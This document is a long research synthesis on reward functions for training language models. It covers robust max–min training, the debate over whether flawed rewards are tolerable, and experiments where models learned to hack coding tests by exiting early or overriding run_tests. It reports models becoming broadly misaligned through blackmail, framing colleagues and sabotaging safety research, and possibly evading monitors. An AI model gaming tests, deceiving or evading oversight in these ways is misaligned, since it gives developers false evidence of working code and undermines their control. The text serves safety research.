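A designer who can check the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour can estimate r directly. If a reviewer grades 100 programs and the grades have a correlation of 0.8 with the proxy, Fisher's transformation gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 0.86. A cautious designer would use 0.72, which lowers the guaranteed gain in the first numerical example from 0.2 to 0.03. In the second example, where the proxy gain is larger, the policy could lose up to 0.26 in true reward.

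Rare exploits are harder to allow for. If the reference policy exits early once in 1,000 programs, there is a 90% chance that a sample of 100 contains no early exit. If the tests and the reviewer agree on every program in the sample, the estimated correlation is 1. The penalty then disappears, and the policy that always exits early gets the same guaranteed gain of 1.52 as the honest one. The real correlation is 0.998, so overestimating r by 0.002 is enough to hide the exploit. The reviewer would need to grade about 3,000 programs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one early exit.

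Small samples can distort the proxy as well. *Sail into the Headwind* studies reward hacking in models that learn from a fixed set of human preferences, and traces it to chance fluctuations in the data, which can make poor answers look better than they are or good answers look worse. Many current methods are vulnerable to both errors.

### Behaviour the reference policy never shows

A correlation measured on the reference policy's behaviour gives no information about behaviour that policy never produces. The true reward for such behaviour could be arbitrarily bad, so both bounds apply only to policies that stay within the reference policy's range of behaviour.

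In principle the penalty enforces this, since the chi-squared divergence becomes infinite if a policy does anything the reference policy never does. But a separate neural network has to estimate the divergence from samples, and it may miss rare behaviour. In the traffic task, the ORPO policy spent about 0.04% of its time on behaviour that the reference policy never showed. Liu and colleagues found no such behaviour in the max–min policy. They excluded this behaviour from the worst-case figures in the table and reported its frequency separately. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the network detected no new behaviour in any policy, but they suspect it may have missed some.

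A language model gives almost every program some tiny probability, so the divergence is rarely infinite but can be very large. If the reference policy writes a program once in a million attempts and the trained policy writes it once in 100, the divergence is about 100. With r at 0.8, that can reduce the guaranteed gain by as much as 6 standard deviations.

The formula gives the same result if the rare program is a correct solution to a hard problem. Developers use reinforcement learning largely to make such solutions common, so the guarantee is weakest where training is most useful. A control engineer who doubts a model's accuracy at high frequencies can make the controller do little there, because most of the useful work is at lower frequencies, but a developer who wants an AI model to learn something new can't avoid unfamiliar behaviour this way.

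### The cost of a wide set

Lowering r adds more harmful reward functions to the set. With r at 0.8, a policy is sure to beat the reference policy if its proxy gain exceeds 0.6√χ². With r at 0.3, the gain must exceed 0.95√χ², and it can never exceed √χ². Almost all of the change in the policy must then go towards raising proxy reward. If no available policy can do that, the best choice under the max–min rule is the reference policy.

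Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this can happen even when a clearly better policy exists. In one version of their example, a model faces an ordinary problem two thirds of the time and an impossible one otherwise. On ordinary problems, the reference policy writes a good program half the time and a bad one the other half.

| Outcome | Frequency under the reference policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
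|---|---|---|---|
| Good program | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad program | 1/3 | −1 | 0 |
| Impossible problem | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.5. A policy that always writes the good program raises both, and its true reward rises by 0.82 standard deviations. But under the worst reward function with the same correlation to the proxy, its reward would fall by 0.41 standard deviations. Much of the variation in the proxy comes from the impossible problems, which the model can't make less frequent, so no policy can raise the proxy reward efficiently enough to guarantee a gain under every reward function with this correlation.

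In the experiments, training with a small r often produced a policy worse than the reference policy. In the tomato environment, the policy trained with r at 0.1 earned a true reward of 0.13, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy. Liu and colleagues attribute such results to excessive caution and suggest starting with a moderate value. But caution alone can't explain a policy far worse than the reference, because a perfectly cautious policy would have matched it. Poor optimisation is probably part of the reason. Training in the tomato environment also started from a random policy, so the algorithm first had to learn to behave like the reference policy.

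### Smaller sets

A designer who knows something about the form of the true reward can shrink the set without raising r. Liu and colleagues tried a version in which the true reward had to be a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights, so the adversary could change only the weights. For traffic, the features were the cars' speed, their acceleration and the distance between them. Control engineers benefit similarly from using the known structure of a model's errors.

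This version produced the only positive worst-case results in the study, 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. It also earned more true reward than the general method, with −675 versus −750 for traffic and −9.9 versus −11.0 for the pandemic. A designer can use the adversary's weights to see which features leave the policy most exposed and revise the proxy accordingly.

The true rewards included features that the designer had left out of training, namely commuting time for traffic and the political cost of lockdowns for the pandemic. When the adversary could also use these features, the worst-case results fell to −0.12 and −0.17, respectively. The narrower set had given a positive guarantee only because it excluded the true reward.

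Designers can also replace the set with an ensemble, which is a short list of learned reward models. For the chatbot, Liu and colleagues trained five small reward models from the same starting model and data, changing only the random seed, and rewarded the chatbot with their average score. Its true reward reached 16.12, compared with 15.97 for the reference policy, 16.32 for max–min training and 16.51 for ORPO. Reward models built this way are likely to share many errors, much like the programs that students wrote separately from one specification. Averaging also doesn't protect against the worst model on the list. Using the lowest of the five scores would be stricter, but it would not help with an error that all five share.

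### Minimising regret

When a designer is unsure of r, choosing the policy with the best worst case over all plausible values tends to favour doing nothing. The designer can instead minimise the largest regret over those values. A policy's regret at a given value of r is how far its worst-case return falls below the best worst-case return that any policy could achieve at that value.

Suppose r might be 0.3 or 0.8, and the only choices are to keep the reference policy or switch to one with a proxy gain of 2 and a divergence of 5. The new policy's guaranteed gain is 1.0 if r is 0.8, but it could lose 0.35 if r is 0.3. The max–min rule favours the reference policy because it never loses anything. The regret rule favours the new policy because switching has a regret of at most 0.35, while keeping the reference policy has a regret of 1.0 if r is 0.8.

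The designer still has to accept a possible loss of 0.35, which may be reasonable for a traffic controller that engineers can switch off but not for an insulin pump. Liu and colleagues suggest minimising regret over r but have not tested it. They expect the main difficulty to be estimating how far the policy has moved from the reference, which their current method measures poorly for rare behaviour.

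## The argument over whether a flawed reward function is acceptable

Max–min training protects a policy against the worst reward function in a set, even if the policy would never have exploited the errors in its proxy. If Alex Turner is right that designers can tolerate reward functions that would be unsafe to maximise, much of this protection is unnecessary. His argument depends on the difference between an agent that tries to score well and one that acquired its values by being scored during training.

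### Turner's argument

Turner starts with an agent that searches for the plan a grader will rate highest. The grader could be a person, a learned model or a formula. If a plan has 20 steps with ten possible actions at each, and only one plan in a million billion fools the grader, there are still 100,000 plans that fool it. An agent that searched every plan would choose one of these if the grader rated it even slightly above the best honest plan. The designer therefore needs a grader with no exploitable error for any possible plan.

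In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*, Turner says he is 95% confident that graders of real-world tasks will always have errors for a superintelligent agent to find. He adds that nobody has written a safe grader even for simple goals, such as making diamonds or copying a single strawberry. He infers that the difficulty comes from letting an agent search against a grader rather than from the complexity of human values.

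He illustrates the alternative with a mother whose son is misbehaving at school. She could make him care about working hard, or she could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. At first he would behave much the same either way. Suppose, though, that she has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realising it, rates plans higher if they involve time near the gym. A boy who cares about her judgement will eventually notice, and will spend less time on his work and more near the gym. If he became far cleverer than his mother, he might find a way to get a perfect rating without doing any work. A boy who cares about working hard would have no reason to use such a trick, because it would not get any work done.

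The boy who values hard work also has to judge his own plans and will sometimes judge them badly. But he considers only a few plans and isn't looking for the ones he is most likely to misjudge. Turner thinks such errors are usually small, as when a researcher in a bad mood rejects the best of three projects.

A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. This reward doesn't match what the trainer ultimately wants, but it helps produce the right behaviour. Turner thinks reward functions for AI are likewise tools for giving an agent good values, so they only have to work in the situations the agent meets while it is learning.

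Turner's main evidence is that people acquired their values this way. The brain has a reward system that reinforces behaviour, yet a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not seeking reward. Turner also cites a 1986 medical case of a woman who could control an electrode implanted in her brain to relieve pain. She found the stimulation so pleasurable that she neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. To Turner, the case shows that the human reward system would be terrible to maximise, although most people who learn from it turn out reasonably well. The case also gives his critics some support, because the woman's existing values did not protect her once she could trigger reward directly.

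### Which situations the reward has to score correctly

With about 100 choices for each character, there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of 1,000 characters. A training run might produce 80,000 of them. A worst-case standard for the coding reward covers all possible programs, while Turner's standard covers only those the model writes.

Turner's essay also reports two positions between these extremes. The AI researcher Daniel Ziegler wants developers to be able to grade every training situation the AI can understand. He also wants the AI to avoid catastrophic decisions in every situation it could meet after training. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human preferences, would accept a reward that is sometimes wrong, as long as it correlates with true value in the states the agent can reach and the agent can't predict where the two differ.

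A policy can learn to exploit a reward function's errors only if they follow a pattern. If a test harness gives the wrong verdict on a random 1% of programs, correct programs receive an average reward of 0.99 and wrong ones receive 0.01, so the policy still gets more reward for writing correct programs. But an early exit makes the harness pass a wrong program every time, so the policy can learn to rely on it.

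Suppose a trainer watches an agent through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever the agent reaches a gold coin at the end of a maze. The agent could, in principle, cover the glass with a screen that shows a false scene. The reward would fail Ziegler's standard as soon as the agent could understand this trick. Turner would not count the flaw as a problem unless the agent tried the trick during training.

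The same example shows that a reward can be correct in every situation the agent visits and still fail to teach the intended value. If the mazes contain only gold coins, the agent may learn to value any metal disc. Turner wrote an imaginary dialogue with the researcher Evan Hubinger, who called it a fairly reasonable picture of his views. Hubinger's character expects the trainer to need extra examples to rule out silver coins. A designer who follows Turner therefore has to score the training situations correctly and also choose situations that separate the intended value from similar ones.

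Turner thinks that early and middle training matter most, because a superintelligent AI could secretly switch off its own learning or write its own reward, and the reward function would then no longer affect it. This reasoning applies only to an AI that can interfere with its own training. The last stages of training still matter for an ordinary coding model, because an exploit that the model finds at that point will change it too.

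He also warns that demands for perfect behaviour can do harm. Suppose developers put a well-meaning AI in an artificial scenario where someone seems to be dying outside the laboratory, and penalise it for going out to help without permission. They want to teach it to stay inside, but may also make it less inclined to help people. Turner offers this as a possible drawback of adversarial training, not as a reason to abandon it.

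### Values that are wrong from the start

An agent with values still needs some way to compare plans. Critics of Turner's argument say the agent can search against this internal evaluator much as it would search against an external grader. In one critic's example, developers reward an agent for making diamonds but sometimes mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones. The agent learns to value the pictures as well, or it learns to value clear, pretty rocks and later fills the world with quartz. The developers would say it had exploited an error, even though it was pursuing what it values.

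Turner replies that an agent able to reflect on its own thinking will try not to fool itself. If it wants diamonds, it can foresee that a plan to trick its own judgement would produce few of them, so it will avoid that plan and may check its judgement more carefully. This answers the worry about self-deception well, but the agent that values quartz is not deceiving itself. A coding model that has come to value passing tests is not deceiving itself either, because an early exit gives it what it values.

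Defenders of Turner's view argued that developers who build an agent to please a grader have to make the agent care about the grader's ratings and also make the grader unexploitable. With an agent that values diamonds, they only have to instil the right value. The critic answered that both designs require developers to judge accurately whether the agent's behaviour is good. If they could do that, they could build a sound grader, and if they couldn't, they would not be able to tell which values they were reinforcing. After a long exchange, one defender still thought the value-based design was more promising but agreed that this was not obvious.

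Optimising a reward function that is only slightly wrong can lead to very poor results. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a simple environment in which this happens because the reward gives a little credit for things that are useful only as a means to the real goal. A coding reward might give 1 for a working program and, because writing tests usually helps, another 0.01 for each test the model writes. A working program with 20 tests earns 1.2, but 1,000 useless tests and no program earn 10.

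Turner instead expects an agent to have many values and to favour plans that satisfy several at once, just as a shopper who wants apples and bananas can buy both on one trip. Some of the values could then be wrong without ruining the result, provided the agent cares enough about people. He admits that a weak value could disappear, as when someone decides their fear of spiders is silly and goes to therapy to remove it.

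The result from Marklund and colleagues concerns an agent that optimises a fixed reward function, so it does not directly refute Turner's view. It would apply to Turner's agent if the agent single-mindedly pursued one flawed value over a very wide range of plans. Turner expects capable agents to search widely, but to pursue several values and have some awareness that they could be mistaken. Nobody has shown that training reliably produces such agents.

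### Training that produces a reward-seeker

Developers can't choose what their agent cares about the way the mother in the example can choose which kind of son she has. Training may produce an agent that cares about the score even if they wanted one that cares about the work. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives reasons to expect this. Seeking reward is a single, simple goal that leads to high reward in every training task, so every task can reinforce it. It also requires less reasoning than some alternatives. An agent that wanted power in the long run would have to work out each time that it should seek reward for now, and training might gradually remove that reasoning if the agent never needed it.

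Turner used to argue that an agent would develop goals other than reward first, because it would have no concept of reward when training began. He has withdrawn this argument for language models, which are trained on text about reward and reward hacking before reinforcement learning starts. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it unless developers instruct the model to seek reward or show it examples of reward-seeking.

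He defines a reward-seeker narrowly, as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward. Many exploits that people call reward hacking do not meet this definition. A model that exits early may have learned a habit, or it may treat passing the tests as the task.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses a broader definition of reward-seeking, which includes any model that changes its behaviour to suit what it believes its grader rewards. By this measure, reward-seeking increased during a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's model o3. This weakens the case for assuming that reward only instils habits, but it does not show that the model wanted reward for its own sake.

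Turner's definition may be too narrow for someone designing a reward function. A model that does whatever makes the tests pass will exploit a flawed harness whether or not it is motivated by the score. Its motives matter more after training. Redwood Research considers fixed habits, such as hard-coding answers, probably less dangerous than a general desire for reward, because they involve less ambition and depend more on familiar circumstances.

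A perfect grader would not solve this problem either. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker trained with one could still behave badly wherever it believed nobody was grading. On this point, the evidence for reward-seeking partly supports Turner's view that developers should pay more attention to what training does to a model and less to perfecting the score.

### When the policy chooses its own training situations

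Turner requires the reward function to be adequate in the situations the agent meets, but those situations depend on what the agent does. If the agent finds an exploit by chance and earns reward, it will try the exploit more often, and situations where the reward function is flawed will make up more of its experience.

Byrnes develops this objection in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He considers a future AI that, like a person, keeps learning while it works. One learning process improves its knowledge of the world, and another adjusts its desires to predict reward more accurately. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the AI's desires fit the reward function, including any flaws in it. If human approval is part of the reward, the AI may eventually learn to get approval by threatening people.

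Turner answers that an agent with good values will protect them. In a reply to *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, he describes an agent that bases its decisions mainly on whether they lead to more diamonds. It would reject a change to its values that led to fewer diamonds, and it would become more careful about further learning once it understood the danger. He accepts that this could go wrong and assumes the agent already values diamonds strongly.

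Byrnes calls this strategy "deliberate incomplete exploration." He has never smoked, for example, because he does not want to become addicted. An AI could likewise avoid a situation in which it expects the reward to change what it wants. To do so, it must understand its own training, foresee the effect and control its actions well enough to stay away.

This is difficult for a language model because it samples each program from its policy, so an early exit can occur by chance. To have a 92% chance of writing no early exits in 80,000 programs, a model would have to reduce the probability of an early exit in each program from one in 1,000 to one in a million. A model at the start of training is unlikely to be both inclined and able to do this.

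The strategy also protects bad values as effectively as good ones. An AI that had already learned to cheat could avoid the situations in which developers would correct it. Developers could instead stop updating its desires, but Byrnes thinks that stopping after a set time would be too crude. The AI would keep meeting new situations, and the values it learned earlier might not cover them. A model that learned what counts as honest work on short exercises may not know how to apply the idea when it manages a company's servers.

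One reviewer of Turner's essay accepts his account of training but is more pessimistic. The reviewer argues that if a reward function does not determine what an agent will value, developers have less control over those values than they thought, which makes their problem harder.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

People on either side of this dispute may say that a designer should assume the worst, but they can mean several things by it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes these meanings in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*.

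The case against accepting a flawed reward function is clearest when there is an actual adversary. If a hostile AI proposes actions and ten clever people check them, it will probably find a harmful action that they miss. Blocking most of its harmful options achieves little if one remains. The rarity of harmful actions doesn't help, because the AI is looking for them. A trained system that pursues reward is an adversary of the reward function in this sense, even if it has no wish to hurt anyone.

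Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, is not an adversary. Shlegeris points out that if half of the policies that training might find were safe, developers would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one. How common dangerous policies are therefore matters, not just whether any exist. A designer who believes that reward only reinforces past behaviour should ask how often training will lead the model to an exploit.

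The case for accepting a flawed reward function can be weak even without an adversary, because most of the solutions that training can find may be bad. If a coding problem is impossible, the only programs that score 1 are exploits, so any reward the model earns on it will reinforce cheating. This applies under both views of reward.

The argument from many components does too. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will join the people who label an AI's training data and corrupt the data, but he thinks there may be 100 other failures that are about as plausible. If they were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be 63%. A coding reward likewise depends on the tests, the harness, the file permissions and the isolation of the computer, and a mistake in any of them can let a wrong program pass.

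Worst-case assumptions can also make a problem easier to analyse. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although they know this is rarely true, because a method that works under that assumption will also work in easier conditions. Reward designers can also assume the worst case, whether or not they think a flawed reward function is acceptable. They would be choosing the assumption for their research rather than predicting that the worst case will happen. But the assumption can make a problem impossible to solve, as it nearly did when Skalse and colleagues considered every possible policy.

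Another of Shlegeris's reasons is that extra work helps less when success is already very likely. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as people do more work, an extra unit of work helps about 25 times as much when the chance is 50% as when it is 99%. Someone who expects most reward functions to be adequate might therefore still study the doubtful ones. Shlegeris also mentions that people tend to be too optimistic about plans, which gives a designer some reason for caution whatever effect reward has.

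His list does not include high stakes as a separate reason, although they are central to safety engineering. High stakes justify requiring a lower probability of failure under either view of reward. The Eurocodes set a higher reliability target where a collapse would do great harm, but they do not require designers to assume that every conceivable overload will occur. A designer can justify a worst-case standard for every possible program only if the stakes are high and there is some reason to think the system will reach the rare failures.

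### An overload, a crack or an open door

An engineer could compare a reward flaw to three kinds of structural or security problem, one of which is a crack. Suppose that, on problems it cannot solve honestly, a model writes a program that exits early one time in 1,000. If the flaw is like a crack, suppose also that each training update raises the odds of an early exit by 10%.

| Comparison | What happens to the exploit | Effect of removing nine tenths of the early exits at the start |
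|---|---|---|
| Rare overload | Stays at one program in 1,000 | Cuts the number of hacks by 90% |
| Crack that grows with use | Reaches half of the programs after about 72 updates | Delays that point by about 24 updates |
| Open door | The model uses it whenever it notices that it pays | Little, if the model can find another exploit |

A rare overload, like an unusually heavy snowfall, does not become more common because it has happened before. Comparing a reward exploit to such an overload assumes that the policy stays the same, or that the exploit earns no more than the behaviour it competes with. The comparison fits a model that has finished training and does the same kind of work as before, and it fits problems that the model nearly always solves, since an early exit then earns no more than an honest solution. In these cases a typical-case standard is reasonable, and the designer can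 decide how many hacks to tolerate.

A crack in a metal part can lengthen each time the load returns. Reinforcement similarly makes an exploit more frequent if it outscores the alternatives, so a low rate at the start of training gives only temporary protection. But reinforcement can't strengthen an exploit until the model has produced it. If the model would exit early only once in a billion programs, a run of 80,000 has about one chance in 12,500 of producing even one early exit. Turner's tolerance for flaws makes most sense in this situation, which assumes that the model discovers exploits by chance and that practice with other exploits does not lead it to new ones.

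How often people have used an unlocked door doesn't show how risky it is, because a burglar who tries every door will find it on the first visit, even if the nine others are locked. Comparing this to a flawed reward function assumes that the model looks for flaws, can recognise them and will use one that it has never practised. A reward-seeker would do this, but so might a model with only a general habit of getting tests to pass. It could read the harness, work out that exit code 0 counts as success and exit early on its first attempt.

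Comparing a flaw in the coding reward to a crack seems the best starting point, because the training algorithm can reinforce only programs that the model has written. The comparison to an open door becomes better as models get better at reasoning about their tests within a single attempt. A designer can't tell whether a flaw is acceptable from the reward function alone, since a flaw in the same harness can be harmless with one model and an open door for another.

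Redwood Research suggests that developers could test what a model would do by putting it in an isolated environment, giving it real control over its own reward and telling it that it has this control. A model that cared only about its current reward would have good reason to set it to the maximum. But the test might miss a reward-seeker that did not believe the offer, and developers who penalised models that failed could simply teach later ones not to believe it.

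## What happens when models are trained on rewards they can game

Researchers have tested how much a flawed reward function matters by training language models on rewards with known exploits. Such a reward can do harm in three ways. The exploit produces bad work, such as a program that exits without solving the problem. Rewarding the exploit can also change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks. And if developers penalise the exploits they notice, the model may learn to hide its exploits. Fixing one of these harms can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

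Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears on unrelated tasks after training on a narrow fault. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original 2025 finding, in which models trained to write insecure code without warning the user went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice.

### Hacking on impossible tests

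Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, looked for the same effect in models that learn to hack a reward. They trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that correct programs fail. A program can still pass by exiting before the tests run, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. The model's instructions included hints about these hacks. Training took only 24 steps, and the runs that learned to hack ended with hack rates close to 100%.

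Jose and Stastny trained the model five times under each condition and gave each run a misalignment score, the average of ten measures. Eight come from an automated auditor, a language model that plays out 101 scenarios with the trained model, which a judge grades for faults such as deceiving users or helping with harmful requests. The other two measures are staged temptations. In one, the model learns that a system that can detect misalignment is about to go into service, and it has information it could use as blackmail to prevent the launch. In the other, the model is a trading assistant that can gain a larger role by framing a human colleague for breaking securities rules.

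Misalignment rose as models learned to hack. The five hacking runs had misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36, compared with roughly 0.24 for the original model in the paper's figures. Misalignment did not rise in runs that never learned to hack, or in models trained on a patched version of the problems where hacks earned no reward.

The effect is modest. Without the blackmail test, the average score rose from 0.265 to 0.298, and Jose and Stastny acknowledge that critics have called such tests unrealistic. An earlier Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found more striking behaviour. As Jose and Stastny describe it, models that had learned to hack coding environments also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

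The broader misalignment seems to develop while the hack is spreading. Once every program in a group hacks the tests, they all earn the same reward and the model stops changing. In a related set of runs, misalignment stayed flat from that point on. A developer who stops a run only once hacking is common may therefore prevent little of it.

The experiment shows what happens when cheating is the only way to earn reward, which can occur by accident in real training sets that contain broken tests. It does not settle whether a rare flaw is tolerable, because from the first step the reward gives honest programs 0 and cheating programs 1 on the training problems. The reward therefore fails both standards, even Turner's, which requires only that a reward work in the situations the model meets while learning. A partial remedy is to let a model give up on a task it cannot complete. In tests of finished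 models, this option substantially reduced exploits but did not eliminate them.

### Permission to cheat

In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that an exploit is allowed. Jose and Stastny added a prompt stating that the only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learned to hack, but its misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack.

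The likely explanation is that a language model learns from its training text to associate cheating with other bad traits. Rewarding it for cheating without permission would then strengthen those traits too. If the prompt allows the exploit, using it is a way of following instructions, so rewarding it would strengthen those traits less.

This is some of the best evidence that developers can tolerate a flawed reward. Changing the prompt removed most of the wider damage even though the tests and exploits stayed the same. This supports Turner's view that the effect of training on the model matters more than whether the reward function is correct. But inoculation did not prevent the bad programs. Patching the tests prevented both harms, so a developer who knows about an exploit and can close it has little reason to permit it instead.

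Other groups have had mixed results. MacDiarmid and colleagues found inoculation the most reliable of the remedies they tried, and Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used it in training its production models. But Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit on the models they tested. Jose and Stastny used a different training environment, so the disagreement may come from the models, the tasks or the prompts. Until the cause is known, developers can't assume that a prompt that protected one model will protect another.

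Inoculation is also hardest to use against unknown exploits, where it would be most valuable. Jose and Stastny cite earlier work by Jose that found complex traits need specific prompts. A developer can write a specific prompt for a known exploit, but could often patch that exploit instead. For an unknown exploit, the developer has to rely on a general statement that hacking is acceptable. The prompt can also speed up hacking by encouraging the model to try exploits it might not have tried otherwise.

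### Documents that praised hacking

A developer might want protection that lasts through later training, including training by someone else who does not use the prompt. Jose and Stastny tried to provide this by changing the model's beliefs about reward hacking. They generated about 56,000 documents, totaling some 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. One was a fictional magazine essay from 2035 about how the industry had learned to value models that find loopholes. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on these documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text.

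The documents worked by every direct test. The model described hacking favourably, defended this view in debates and under hostile instructions, and approved of its own hacked programs more than the original model did. But when it then learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all higher than the five ordinary hacking runs. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so the chance of this split would be 1 in 126, or 0.008, if the documents had made no difference.

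Part of the gap existed before reinforcement learning. The documents alone raised the model's score on the blackmail test from about 0 to about 0.9, for reasons Jose and Stastny cannot fully explain. Leaving that test out gives a fairer estimate of how much hacking added to the gap.

| Starting model | Tests used in training | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Open to hacks | 0.265 | 0.298 |
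| Llama-3.3-70B with documents | Open to hacks | 0.298 | 0.432 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with documents | Patched | 0.298 | 0.334 |

Training on patched tests raised the document-trained model's score by 0.036, about as much as hacking raised the ordinary model's score. The document-trained model ended 0.098 higher when it could hack the tests than when it could not, so hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

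Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to break an existing association between hacking and misbehaviour. To check this, they wrote about 19,000 documents that linked hacking to something new, a preference for judging actions by their consequences. Models trained on these documents gave more consequentialist answers after learning to hack, while neither the documents nor the hacking had much effect alone. Documents can therefore create a new association that later training brings out, but at this scale they didn't remove the existing one and may have strengthened it.

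Another, simpler reason may be that the imaginary essay praises models that find loopholes and report them, whereas training rewarded the model for using loopholes without reporting them. Jose and Stastny accept that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better. They used one model, one environment and 200 million tokens, far fewer than the hundreds of billions or trillions in a model's original training.

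The failure matters for anyone who approves a model based on its behaviour. A reviewer who questioned the document-trained model at length would have concluded that hacking was now harmless to it. But what the model wrote about hacking poorly predicted how further training would change the model.

### From trivial hacks to serious ones

Aviation engineers require more assurance for systems whose failure could do more harm. A reward designer who did the same might tolerate exploits in programming puzzles, where failures do little harm. This makes sense only if learning an exploit in one task doesn't change how the model behaves in others.

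*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a test of that assumption. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, in this case hacks that did only minor harm. After this training, the rate of successful hacking rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking would do serious harm. After fine-tuning on tasks without any oversight, the rate of hacks that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. GPT-4.1 changed more than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which suggests that more capable models may generalise further from such training.

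All of the tasks were synthetic and similarly structured, so the model may have learned to hack tasks of that form regardless of the stakes. It might behave differently in a real hospital system. Still, the result suggests that a model that learns to exploit low-stakes training tasks can go on to cause more serious harm.

The starting rates were also high. Without any fine-tuning, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini hacked more than half of the tasks in which success required both causing serious harm and evading oversight. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A lower rate of cheating gives training fewer exploits to reinforce at the start, but it doesn't show how those models would change if training rewarded cheating.

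### An exploit the model seldom tried

An experiment with Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, is closer to the situation in which a typical-case standard seems reasonable. The model trained on medium and hard programming problems with correct tests, so a program could earn the reward by solving the problem. The harness ran the tests by calling a function named run_tests, but a program could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. The prompt named the function but did not explain the loophole.

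Before training, only 0.09% of the model's programs exploited or tried to exploit this flaw. If each training step covered 256 programs, that is about one attempt every four or five steps. A designer who examined 1,000 programs at the start would probably have found one attempt or none. Yet the hack became dominant after 80 to 100 steps. By step 200, 79% of the programs written for a separate set of problems were hacks, and another 14% solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

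The reward therefore nearly met the typical-case standard at first but failed it badly within 100 steps, much as a small crack grows under repeated loading. The model used the exploit without being given a hint, even though the problems were solvable. In some runs, it also began to give correct answers less often, because it could earn the reward by replacing the tests.

The researchers compared two ways of using a monitor to stop this. One subtracted a penalty from the reward for each program the monitor flagged, and the other excluded flagged programs from training. They tried both with a perfect monitor, with perfect monitors with random errors added, and with two realistic monitors. One realistic monitor was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and the other was a language model that judged each program.

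| Monitor | Treatment of flagged programs | Hacking after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 79% |
| Perfect | Penalty | about 0% |
| Perfect | Discarded | 0.9% |
| 90% accurate | Penalty | 15% on average, from one failed run |
| Probe, 80% accurate during training | Penalty | 0% |
| Language-model judge, about 50% accurate | Discarded | Two of three runs learned to hack |

Discarding flagged programs didn't prevent all hacks, even with a perfect monitor. The monitor flagged only programs that needed to replace the tests to pass, so correct programs that also replaced them stayed in the training data. The model therefore replaced the tests more and more often, and some hacks followed. Penalizing flagged programs worked better because it discouraged whatever they had in common.

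Accuracy was a poor way to rank the monitors. The probe was less accurate than the artificial monitor with a 10% error rate, yet it prevented hacking completely. The language-model judge was wrong about half the time but still caught about 85–95% of the hacks, and it gave some protection when used for penalties. Accuracy also counts false alarms, which penalised or removed legitimate programs, so less accurate monitors generally produced models that were worse at programming. At the same accuracy, discarding programs reduced performance slightly less than penalising them.

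Most runs either avoided hacking almost entirely or jumped to a rate of 40–60%. That makes a safety margin hard to measure, because a run that is close to failing can look the same as one that is safe. In one failed run, the 90% accurate monitor missed a few hacks around step 50, and the high rewards they earned were enough to make hacking spread. The monitors also became about 16 percentage points less accurate during runs in which the models learned to hack. The models may have learned to evade them, but with only three runs per setting, the researchers could not be sure.

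They also tested inoculation prompting, but unlike Jose and Stastny, they wanted to know whether the model would stop hacking once the prompt was removed. It rarely hacked in some runs, but in others it had learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that protected best against hacking also reduced programming ability the most. The study did not measure wider misalignment, so it does not contradict the finding that inoculation can prevent it. It does show that permitting the hack during training is an unreliable way to get honest programs afterwards.

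### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Inoculation may also leave some of the wider damage in place, where ordinary tests miss it. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment: a model behaves well in general but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training.

In the simplest example, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The fine-tuned model never gave a misaligned answer when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip.

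The effect was larger with insecure code. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure programs and 10% were ordinary helpful answers, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding figures were at most 2.1% and 43.3%. Training on 10,000 further examples of good behaviour did not remove the problem.

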